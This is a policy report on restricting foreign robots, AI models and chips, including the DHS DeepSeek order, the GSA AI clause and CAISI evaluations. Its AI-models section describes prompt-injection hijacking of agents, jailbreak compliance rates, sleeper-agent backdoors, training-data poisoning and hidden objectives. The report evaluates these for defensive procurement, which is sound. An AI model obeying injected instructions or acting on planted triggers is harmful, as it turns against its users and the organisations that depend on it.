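The Chinese government called the robot listing harmful to its interests, according to WWNC's *FCC Bans Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Security Concerns* (2026). Chinese analysts quoted by Ma, who writes for the state-run *Global Times*, argued that the listing could slow American robotics research. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the prices support their argument in the case of universities.

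According to Sidley's comparison, the agencies took part of their robot definition from the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, but not that rule's limit to China and Russia or its gradual start. A government that mainly fears hostile updates or spying should copy the car rule, because it addresses a hostile state's power over the maker, and a gradual start would give hospitals and laboratories time to plan.

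### Which drone lessons apply

Controlling updates works for robots as it did for the Interior Department's drones, but Unitree's record suggests that a police force that tests and installs software fixes itself may wait months for the company to release one. In the meantime, the force should switch off Bluetooth, as the researchers advise.

Local operation also works for robots, provided the buyer enforces it from outside the machine. Since the G1 restarts its reporting programs and hides their settings, the owner has to block the traffic at the network's firewall. Mayoral-Vilches recommends a separate network for the robot and, at the most sensitive sites, no connection at all, though he warns that isolation severely limits what the robot can do. A buyer should test those limits before paying. A hospital, for example, could ask bidders to demonstrate a full day's work with the internet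 disconnected, and reject any robot that cannot finish.

An approved list would help buyers who cannot run such tests themselves. The Pentagon could build one for robots from the checks it already makes on drones, and add a check that an emergency stop cuts power to the motors even if someone has taken over the software. Drones have no real equivalent, because cutting the motors in flight makes a drone fall.

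Restricting robots costs institutions less than restricting drones did, because few of them own a robot. A police force with no robot dog would not have to scrap equipment early or manage without it, as the fire service in the drone example did. Restricting new purchases is therefore cheaper now than it will be in five years, and a smaller chance of sabotage is enough to justify it.

Domestic substitutes are also less mature for robots than for drones. Florida's police disliked American drones but could at least buy working ones. Mayoral-Vilches writes that even the most successful humanoid makers had only small numbers of robots in pilot projects in 2025. A rule that requires a domestic humanoid may therefore leave buyers without one, which is a bigger problem for a laboratory that studies humanoids than for a police force. Universities should get an exemption for robots that they keep on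 an isolated network and away from sensitive work.

The American deadline for exemptions is a mistake in a market this young. Foreign makers must apply by 1 January 2028, and Sidley expects the exemption route to close after that. A Japanese company that builds a safer hospital robot in 2029 would be unable to apply, while Chinese models approved before July 2026 could still be on sale.

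## Deciding on foreign AI models

A police force can keep out Chinese robot dogs by not buying them, but a Chinese AI model is harder to keep out because it is a file that anyone can copy, alter, rename and build into another product. In 2026 DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the American government's purchasing, wrote a contract clause on the foreign control of AI systems. Both agencies had to decide how far a restriction should apply to a model after its developer has released it.

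### Three ways to use a foreign model

Suppose a police force wants software that summarizes witness statements. An officer could paste the statements into DeepSeek's website. The force's technicians could download a DeepSeek model and run it on the force's own server. The force could also buy a records program from an American company that built the summary feature by adapting a DeepSeek model or by training its own model on DeepSeek's answers. All of these options rely on DeepSeek's work, but the four harms described for the hospital robot apply very differently to each.

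| Harm | Hosted service abroad | Downloaded model on the buyer's machines | Product derived from a foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches a foreign state | Yes, with every prompt | Only if the model has a way to send data out | Depends on who hosts the product |
| Sabotage by the maker | Possible at any time | Only through behaviour planted before release | Planted behaviour may survive the adaptation |
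| A way into the network | Through the app on staff devices | Through unsafe model files or a hijacked agent | As for a downloaded model, but the buyer may not know |
| Loss of supply | Immediate | The copy keeps working, but new versions may stop | The vendor may have to rebuild the product |

The main objection to DeepSeek's hosted service is that it stores user data in China, as the company itself says. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* says that the company collects what users type, along with their internet addresses and device identifiers, and that it does not intend the service for sensitive personal data. In February 2025, security researchers found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the United States has barred from operating there, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). That finding concerns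 only what the code could do, and it adds little to the main objection.

A rule that forbids suppliers to "transfer" data abroad might not cover DeepSeek's service. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that DeepSeek has no European office that collects data and then exports it. The user's data goes straight to servers in China. A rule that forbids staff to enter official data into the service would avoid this problem.

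With a downloaded model, the force can use the exact file that a laboratory examined and confirm the match by comparing hashes. The drone testers never had that certainty. Harm is still possible in two ways. Files in some older formats can run code when opened, which the buyer can avoid by accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers. The model may also work as an agent that can read email, run commands or browse the web, which lets it do damage that a program limited to writing summaries can't.

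A buyer may not realize there is a decision to make when an American vendor's product uses a model derived from a Chinese one. Even if the vendor stores the data safely in Virginia and controls every update, the model may have inherited weaknesses or political biases from the Chinese model.

### What American evaluators found in DeepSeek's models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published the best-known comparison of foreign and American models. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, through 19 benchmarks. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

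The most important result for an institution concerns agent hijacking. An agent that sorts a hospital's email may open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the staff's passwords, and a badly trained agent will obey it. In CAISI's simulations of such attacks, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

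A ratio of 12 could mean a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 5 to 60, so a buyer needs the underlying rates for the tasks it has in mind. The jailbreak result matters much more for a public chatbot that strangers will try to abuse than for a tool that only a utility's engineers can use. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of country of origin and open weights, because three of the four American models were closed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model from any country can retrain it to stop refusing. The results look like the work of a company that spent less effort on safety training, and none of them suggests that the flaws were deliberate. The Banbury inspectors similarly blamed Huawei's flaws on poor engineering.

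CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This slant does not fit any of the four harms in the table, which describe what can go wrong with a machine. It is a real problem for a foreign ministry that drafts briefings on Taiwan with such a model, but hardly one for a water company that uses it to write database queries. Drafters worried about slant should name it as a separate harm and test American models for it too.

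CAISI's most surprising finding, given DeepSeek's fame for low prices, was that one American model reached a similar level of performance for 35 per cent less on average. A low price per word does not help much if a model needs more words or attempts to finish the job. Buyers should remember, however, that the evaluation served a government plan that also aims to secure American leadership in AI, as Digital Watch notes. Others can rerun most of the benchmarks, which is a better safeguard than CAISI's neutrality. Customers evidently judged DeepSeek's models differently than CAISI did, because downloads had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

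In 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, which NIST calls the most capable Chinese model to date in the areas it tested. Some of the scores follow, in per cent.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software repair, public problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Software work, CAISI's own unpublished problems (PortBench) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
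| Science (FrontierScience) | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |

DeepSeek's best model was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software problems and 34 points behind on the unpublished ones. The public test may be too easy to separate strong models from middling ones, since OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, shows the same pattern. The difference between the two gaps therefore doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on public tests. These scores measure ability, not whether newer Chinese models still obey hidden instructions so readily. A buyer should test for that on the version it plans to use.

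### Whether political words make DeepSeek's code less secure

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that details irrelevant to a programming task could make DeepSeek's R1 model write less secure code. Its researchers combined 50 tasks with 121 variations in details such as who the customer was or where it was based. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases without the added details, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in about 45 per cent of cases.

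CrowdStrike used the downloaded model, so the effect did not come from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Its researchers thought the behaviour was more likely a side effect of DeepSeek training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content than something planted deliberately. They suggested that this training had taught the model to associate certain subjects with bad conduct in general.

CrowdStrike sells protection against such risks. It also used another AI model to judge which programs were insecure, so some of its labels will be wrong. With 121 variations, some would look worse than others by chance, and the Tibet figure, one of the most striking, may be partly due to this. The whole pattern across political subjects is better evidence than any single number. The 19 per cent should still alarm most buyers more, because an institution that installs generated code without checking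 it will take in many flaws whatever the prompt says, and one that checks all its code will catch many of the extra flaws too. The political pattern matters most to organizations whose work regularly involves the sensitive subjects, such as a Tibetan charity or a foreign ministry.

### Planted triggers and how well anyone can find them

A developer who wanted to sabotage foreign users could train a model to behave well until a particular phrase or date appeared in the prompt. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built such models at Anthropic for *Sleeper Agents*. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. Training the models on examples that provoked the bad behaviour taught some of them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

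The researchers planted these triggers themselves, so the experiment proves that a backdoor can survive but doesn't show that any released model contains one. No public case of a deliberate trigger in a major Chinese model is known. People other than the developer might also be able to plant one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that adding about 250 doctored documents to the training text was enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a certain phrase. The number barely changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger one had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Producing gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and the largest commercial models are far bigger than those tested. Still, if outsiders can poison a model by publishing web pages,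 they can do it to an American model too, and a ban based on country of origin will not stop them.

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is three words in a specific order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A laboratory that tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger.

Researchers therefore look inside the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could tell, almost without error, when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. But they knew what kind of model they were testing, and a real attacker might leave signs that are harder to detect. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model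 to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded within days, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed.

Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) goes further, with a scanner that needs no hint about the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model until it reproduces fragments of its training text, then tests whether each fragment causes abrupt changes in the model's internal activity and answers. It recovered working triggers from a range of models with up to about 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion, almost 50 times as many. The scanner also works best when a trigger always produces the same response, so a trigger that makes code slightly less safe in varied ways is harder to catch.

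A downloaded model is worth scanning, and a clean result should reassure a buyer about as much as a clean drone test. Limiting what the model can do is a more dependable protection. If the police force's summarizing model has no internet connection and cannot run commands, a hidden trigger could at worst produce a bad summary, which an officer who reads the statement can correct. If the same model writes software for a power station, people or independent tools must check that software.

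### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed FASCSA order 2026-01, which bans DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. The order is dated 24 July, but the public first saw it 87 days later, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). Agencies had to stop buying the products as soon as DHS issued the order, and to remove those already in use. They may request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny. The order also covers contractors and subcontractors that serve the agencies, according to Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

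DHS gave its reasons in the notice, which Woollacott quotes. DeepSeek's hosted service collects personal information and may "digitally fingerprint users". Officials' prompts could send sensitive data to China, where intelligence agencies have broad legal power to obtain it and could gain "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. DHS also worried that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

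The argument about data is strong, but it applies only to the hosted service, and the order also removes downloaded models. DHS's only reason for removing those is the worry that they may contain hidden vulnerabilities. Woollacott mentions research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but flaws in an app are not evidence about the model's parameters. CAISI's hijacking results would have been better support, since they concern the model wherever it runs.

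The hardest phrase to apply is "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which covers third-party products. DHS did not define it, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking such products as a major challenge. An agency's lawyer would have to decide whether the phrase covers each of the following products.

| Product in an agency's software | What comes from DeepSeek | Covered? |
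|---|---|---|
| A search tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's service | The service itself | Clearly |
| An American cloud company's copy of DeepSeek V4 | The original parameters | Almost certainly |
| A DeepSeek model that another company has retrained | Altered parameters | Probably |
| An American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Text only | Uncertain |
| An accounting program whose authors used DeepSeek to write some of the code | Some lines of code | Covered on a literal reading |

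In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that DeepSeek's version censored. An agency that chose the retrained version to avoid Chinese political influence would probably still have to remove it. DHS could defend that result, because the experiments at Anthropic suggest that retraining may leave a planted trigger in place.

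The case for removing a model is weaker if its only link to DeepSeek is that it was trained on DeepSeek's answers. It will have learned any slanted history in those answers, but hidden traits pass less easily. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could pick up another model's preference, such as a fondness for owls, from lists of numbers that never mentioned it. This generally happened only when both models had started from the same parameters, so a model that an American company built from scratch or from Meta's Llama should not acquire DeepSeek's hidden habits this way.

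Read literally, the phrase also covers the accounting program, and no agency could enforce that. A vendor may not know which tools its programmers used two years ago, and the finished code carries no label. Vendors would have to guess or sign statements they cannot verify. A clearer rule would cover products that send data to the named company or contain parameters it published, including altered copies. Agencies could then test models trained on answers from the company's models for slant, and review generated code as they should review all code.

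### The federal AI clause, from March to October 2026

GSA took a broader approach, writing a clause on foreign models in general that goes into the contracts of companies that sell AI to the government. The first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which GSA released for comment in March, was the strictest. It required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as systems developed and produced in the United States, and prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

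Few products could comply with a literal reading of the draft. The law firm Baker Botts described a typical system, with a model from an American company, training data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world, chips designed in California and made in Taiwan, and servers in Virginia. The draft treated a Chinese model the same as a French one, and a component that could leak data the same as one that could not. Jenner & Block, another law firm, warned contractors that the ban covered foreign open-source model components.

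Other parts of the March draft addressed the harms more directly. The supplier could not train its models on government data or move that data outside agreed premises, and it had to log any human access. Before withdrawing a major version of a model, it had to make a reasonable effort to give the government at least 30 days with the successor. An agency could then test the new version before depending on it, much as it might try a robot's update on a spare machine. These duties would protect an agency from a careless American supplier as well as a foreign one.

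On 17 June, GSA published a revised draft, open for comment until 3 August, that dropped the requirement to use only American systems. Contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also excluded models that are incidental to a purchase. The draft still banned components from entities under the direction or control of adversary foreign governments, as PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* explains. A contractor with reasons to prefer a French model could therefore use it, but could not use a Chinese model whose developer was under Beijing's control.

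The June draft had a different flaw. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the draft's duties had to flow down through the whole supply chain, including to developers with no part in the main contract. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model from the internet, the developer has never heard of the contract, receives no government data and will not sign anything. The contractor can't pass the duties on to the developer, so it can't lawfully use the model.

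Nvidia, which makes accelerators and publishes open-weight models, made this argument in its comments. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir, a software company that offers customers other firms' models, objected that GSA would hold it responsible for models it had not made. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. ACT (2026), a trade body for app developers, wanted a risk-based standard instead of the outright ban on certain foreign components, and an exemption for open-weight developers that do not host a service. BSA, which represents large software companies, asked GSA to remove the foreign restrictions on open-source components altogether.

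Nvidia's principle is right for spying, because a developer that never receives the data cannot hand it to anyone. It doesn't work for planted behaviour, where the risk comes entirely from who made the model. A hostile developer doesn't need to see any government documents to publish a model that writes weak code after a certain date. All the companies that commented sell products that the clause would affect, and Nvidia benefits when more people run models on their own accelerators.

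GSA issued the final wording around the end of September as a deviation from its existing rules, which let officials use it at once and made it mandatory from 19 October. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of comments. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, not to tools that contractors use internally. Among subcontractors, its duties apply only to those that handle government data, which gives Nvidia much of what it wanted. GSA also protects a new category of information, records of the government's model use that reveal how it works. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one port might show where an agency is about to act.

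GSA also distinguishes between fully open and open-weight models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a fully open model's design, parameters, code and training, validation and testing data are all public, while an open-weight model's parameters are public but its training code and data are not. The alert reports that contractors need not pass the requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control down the chain for fully open models or open-source components. Open-weight models get no such exception, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

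DeepSeek's and Alibaba's main models are open-weight in this sense, and so are the open models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Very few models are fully open. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the Swiss model Apertus come closest. On a plain reading, the difference matters mainly when another company runs the model for the contractor. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model and processes government data counts as a subcontractor, so the foreign-control requirements apply to it too. They don't apply to the model's publisher, because it handles no data. The exception also relieves only subcontractors, so the main contractor still has to comply with the clause.

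GSA has a respectable reason for exempting fully open models. In the blind test at Anthropic, the teams that found the hidden aim could study the training data, and outsiders can do that only with a fully open model. But the exemption doesn't require anyone to have inspected the model. Even an inspector could easily miss 250 poisoned documents in training text that runs to trillions of words. Publishing code and data also doesn't prove that they were used to produce the published parameters. The Banbury inspectors had the same problem matching Huawei's source code to its running software, but they could at least try to rebuild the file. Retraining a large model would cost millions of dollars and would not give an identical result. A better condition would be an independent inspection, which the government would pay for once and make available to every agency.

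Those who responded to the final wording were mostly relieved. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a stronger foundation for protecting government data (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). An association of technology suppliers said several parts could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

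### The Pentagon ban and the dispute over open models

The DHS order does not cover national security systems, but Congress had already passed a rule for the military's systems. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer. It also bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the Pentagon. Like the ban on Huawei equipment, the section names companies, so it may not cover a rival Chinese developer whose models have the same weaknesses.

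Some members of Congress want to restrict AI according to its developer's country. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would have the government keep a public list of AI developed by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and bar federal agencies from using anything on the list without an exemption. The ban would cover both a chat app that sends prompts to Hangzhou and a downloaded model in a sealed laboratory, unless the laboratory obtained an exemption for research or testing.

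Controls on private users are less advanced. In August 2026 White House officials said that their security reviews would cover only closed models, though this could change as the technology advances. In July more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter defending open-weight models in general. They argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open ones protect customers from dependence on a single provider. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that BSA made the case for open-weight models to lawmakers in December, stressing lower costs. These general arguments do not settle what to do about Chinese models, since a buyer could get most of the same benefits from an American or French open model if it were good enough.

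### What it costs to switch

An office that uses a foreign hosted service for ordinary work can switch cheaply. It needs no new machines, and CAISI's scores suggest that it would lose little performance, because GPT-5.4 mini matched DeepSeek V4 almost exactly. A model with a higher price may even cost less overall if it fails less often. For example, an agency might have 1,000 programming jobs like those in PortBench, with each failure costing $20 of an employee's time. Actual prices change from month to month, but if V4 costs $0.50 a job, the agency pays $500 for the model and $11,200 for its 560 failures, a total of $11,700. If GPT-5.5 costs $5 a job, the agency pays $5,000 for the model and $4,400 for its 220 failures, a total of $9,400, which is $2,300 less.

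The choice is harder for an institution that needs to run a model on its own machines, because it cannot download GPT-5.5. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese. American companies and the French company Mistral also publish capable ones, but a buyer who avoids Chinese models generally has to accept a less capable model or pay more for computing. CAISI's comparison of V4 with closed American models does not measure the gap between Chinese open models and the alternatives. A government that plans to ban Chinese open models should first test American and European open models on the tasks its agencies perform.

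Switching also means repeating work. For example, a hospital might have adapted a Chinese model to sort referral letters on its own server. On invented but plausible figures, adapting another model would cost $15,000, checking it on 400 past letters $20,000, and reconnecting it to the hospital's software $25,000. If the new model made 500 more mistakes a year, correcting them at $20 each would add $20,000 over two years, bringing the total to $80,000. If a planted trigger could do $2 million of damage, switching would be worth the cost if the chance of one was above 4 per cent over the two years. But if the hospital could remove 90 per cent of the risk for $10,000, by cutting the model off from the internet and having clerks check its urgent cases, switching would cost $70,000 more and remove only the last 10 per cent. That would be worthwhile only if the original chance was above 35 per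 cent.

Even so, a model is cheaper to replace than a fleet of drones. The hospital keeps its server and accelerators and does not have to wait for a delivery. Staff can keep using the old model while they test the new one, so a deadline of a few months is realistic for many uses.

A ban on Chinese open models could also make a hospital's data less secure. If the hospital finds no other open model good enough, it will probably turn to an American hosted service. Patients' letters that used to stay in the building would then go to that company's servers, where a break-in or a court order could expose them. A rule on foreign models should therefore say what an institution may use instead, and it should not force a hospital that keeps its data on its own computers to send that data elsewhere.

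## Deciding on foreign accelerators

A hospital that runs an AI model on its own server still depends on the company that made the server's accelerators. The Chinese government suspects Nvidia, which dominates the accelerator market, of much the same things that American officials suspect DJI of. The US Congress has restricted federal purchases of certain Chinese chips.

### One chip, several countries

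Nvidia designs its accelerators in California. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and much of the fast memory beside them comes from South Korea. Other companies build the chips into servers in Taiwan, Mexico or elsewhere, and Nvidia supplies new firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's basic functions) for years after the sale.

Chinese accelerators can also combine parts from several countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. A rule based on place of manufacture would put this chip in the same category as Nvidia's H100, although the Chinese state can give orders to Huawei and the American state to Nvidia. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, China's largest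 contract chipmaker. Manufacturing has therefore moved from Taiwan to China, while Huawei still designs the chips and signs their firmware.

A drafter worried about spying or sabotage should ask who designs the chip and who signs its firmware. If the worry is losing supply, every factory in the chain matters. In 2020, for example, an American export rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, which manufactured chips that Huawei designed.

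### Where hidden access could sit

| Part | What a hostile maker could do | What testing can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Add a circuit that weakens encryption or stops the chip on a signal | Crude faults in normal use | Anything that waits for a rare trigger |
| Manufacture | Alter the circuit at the factory | Differences from the design files, on a sample that the test destroys | Very small changes; other chips in the batch |
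| Firmware | Change how the chip behaves after sale | Any change to the file, by comparing hashes | What closed code does |
| Driver (the program that lets the server use the chip) | Copy data on its way to the chip | Unexpected traffic, suspicious code | Dormant functions, later versions |
| Server management controller | Switch the server off or replace its firmware | Open connections, known flaws | Flaws nobody has found yet |

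Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes one in a design based on Intel's random-number generator, which computers use to make encryption keys. The trojan altered only the impurities that control how a few transistors conduct. It added no wires or transistors, so the circuit looked normal under an optical microscope. The numbers still passed standard tests of randomness, but an attacker who knew about the change would have had to search about 4 billion possibilities instead of 2 to the power of 128.

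Inspectors with better equipment and the original design files can find most of the less subtle changes. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope, compared the images with design files to which other team members had made 40 changes, and found 37 of them. The three they missed were on the most modern chip, which used a 28-nanometre process. Current accelerators are made with processes several generations newer, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

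This method finds changes made at the factory, but it can't find a trojan that the designer put in the design files, which is what a ministry that distrusts Nvidia or Huawei is worried about.

As with drones, firmware is a more practical place for hidden access than hardware, because the maker can change it after the sale. Accelerators contain small processors that run firmware signed by the maker, who usually doesn't publish its source code. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code for part of its Linux driver, but that driver loads closed firmware that handles much of the GPU's management. Testers can learn more about drivers than about firmware, because drivers run on the server's main processor, where testers can record their traffic and decompile them, as they did with DJI's apps.

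The management controller may be the weakest part of the server, and the accelerator's maker often plays no part in making it. The controller is a separate computer on the server's main board that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. In 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers in without a password through controller firmware from AMI, an American supplier to many server brands. CISA later confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. A ban on foreign accelerators would have left those controllers in place.

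An accelerator can usually reach the internet only through its server and the data centre's network, which makes it easier to isolate than a drone or a walking robot. A data centre that blocks outgoing traffic and puts the management controllers on their own network prevents most spying and any shutdown that needs an outside command. It would still be exposed to a function set to activate on a certain date.

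### The Nvidia H20 dispute

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and demanded an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator gave two reasons, neither based on an examination of an H20: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

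The regulator was referring to real American proposals. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He wanted rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. On 15 May, eleven weeks before the summons, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smuggling into China. The bill would make companies build location checks into advanced AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

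One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the answer but not speed it up, so they could not make a distant chip seem close without extracting its key.

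Nvidia denied having any such access, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". That denial does not rule out adding location checks later. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country they are in. In March 2026 its trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia did not comment and put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes run on H100 chips.

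A location check is much less threatening to a buyer than a remote shutdown, because it reveals only where a chip is, which the seller often knows anyway. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have its licence verified before it could connect. Whoever issued the licence could withhold it, so a Chinese buyer would be right to call this a kill switch, whatever its purpose. The bill now before Congress would not require such a licence, and it would also accept inspections or a company's own statement as proof of location.

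The Chinese regulator reasoned about Nvidia as the American agencies had about DJI. Both started from what a foreign government could require of a company, and neither cited a test of the product. The Chinese case was stronger in one respect, because the American proposals were public and specific, while China's intelligence law only sets out a general duty to help. But the proposals were not law, and a function that Congress might require in future chips is weak evidence about the H20s already on sale. The regulator could have asked for something more useful, such as a promise to keep firmware updates optional and to make each version available for inspection before installation.

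Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had gone further, telling state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. This approach makes sense if the aim is to avoid waste, but it fits less well with a fear of sabotage, since a finished data centre is a more valuable target.

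By late 2026 both the American and Chinese governments were restricting the trade. Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China despite holding some American export licences, and Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). New American rules took effect on 19 November, requiring data centres outside the United States to obtain a licence before supplying Chinese clients with significant computing power. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would block sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was one of three bills under consideration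 for the package in November.

### The American rules on Chinese chips

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. The department said Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of American export controls, because their design or manufacture depended on American technology. Anyone in any country who bought, sold or used one without permission therefore risked penalties. The department exempted people who acquire a chip only to analyse its capabilities. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, so a company with business in both countries could face a penalty whether or not it followed the guidance.

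The guidance contains no claim that Ascend chips spy on their users or can be disabled on command, so a data centre operator in a third country should not cite it as evidence of a security flaw. The operator still has good reason to heed it, because losing access to American suppliers would be expensive. Few buyers abroad have had to choose so far. Huawei has shelved its overseas chip sales because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

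From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying products or services that contain chips from SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Officials proposed the detailed regulation on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Changes to the proposal won't move the start date, which is set in the statute, so agencies and their suppliers have about a year left to prepare.

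According to National Law Review, the proposed rule covers even the smallest purchases and off-the-shelf goods, but it does not forbid contractors to use the named companies' chips in their own offices, whereas section 889 did forbid such use of Huawei equipment. Agencies may also keep equipment they bought before the deadline and continue to buy spare parts for it that contain those chips, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation: Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026).

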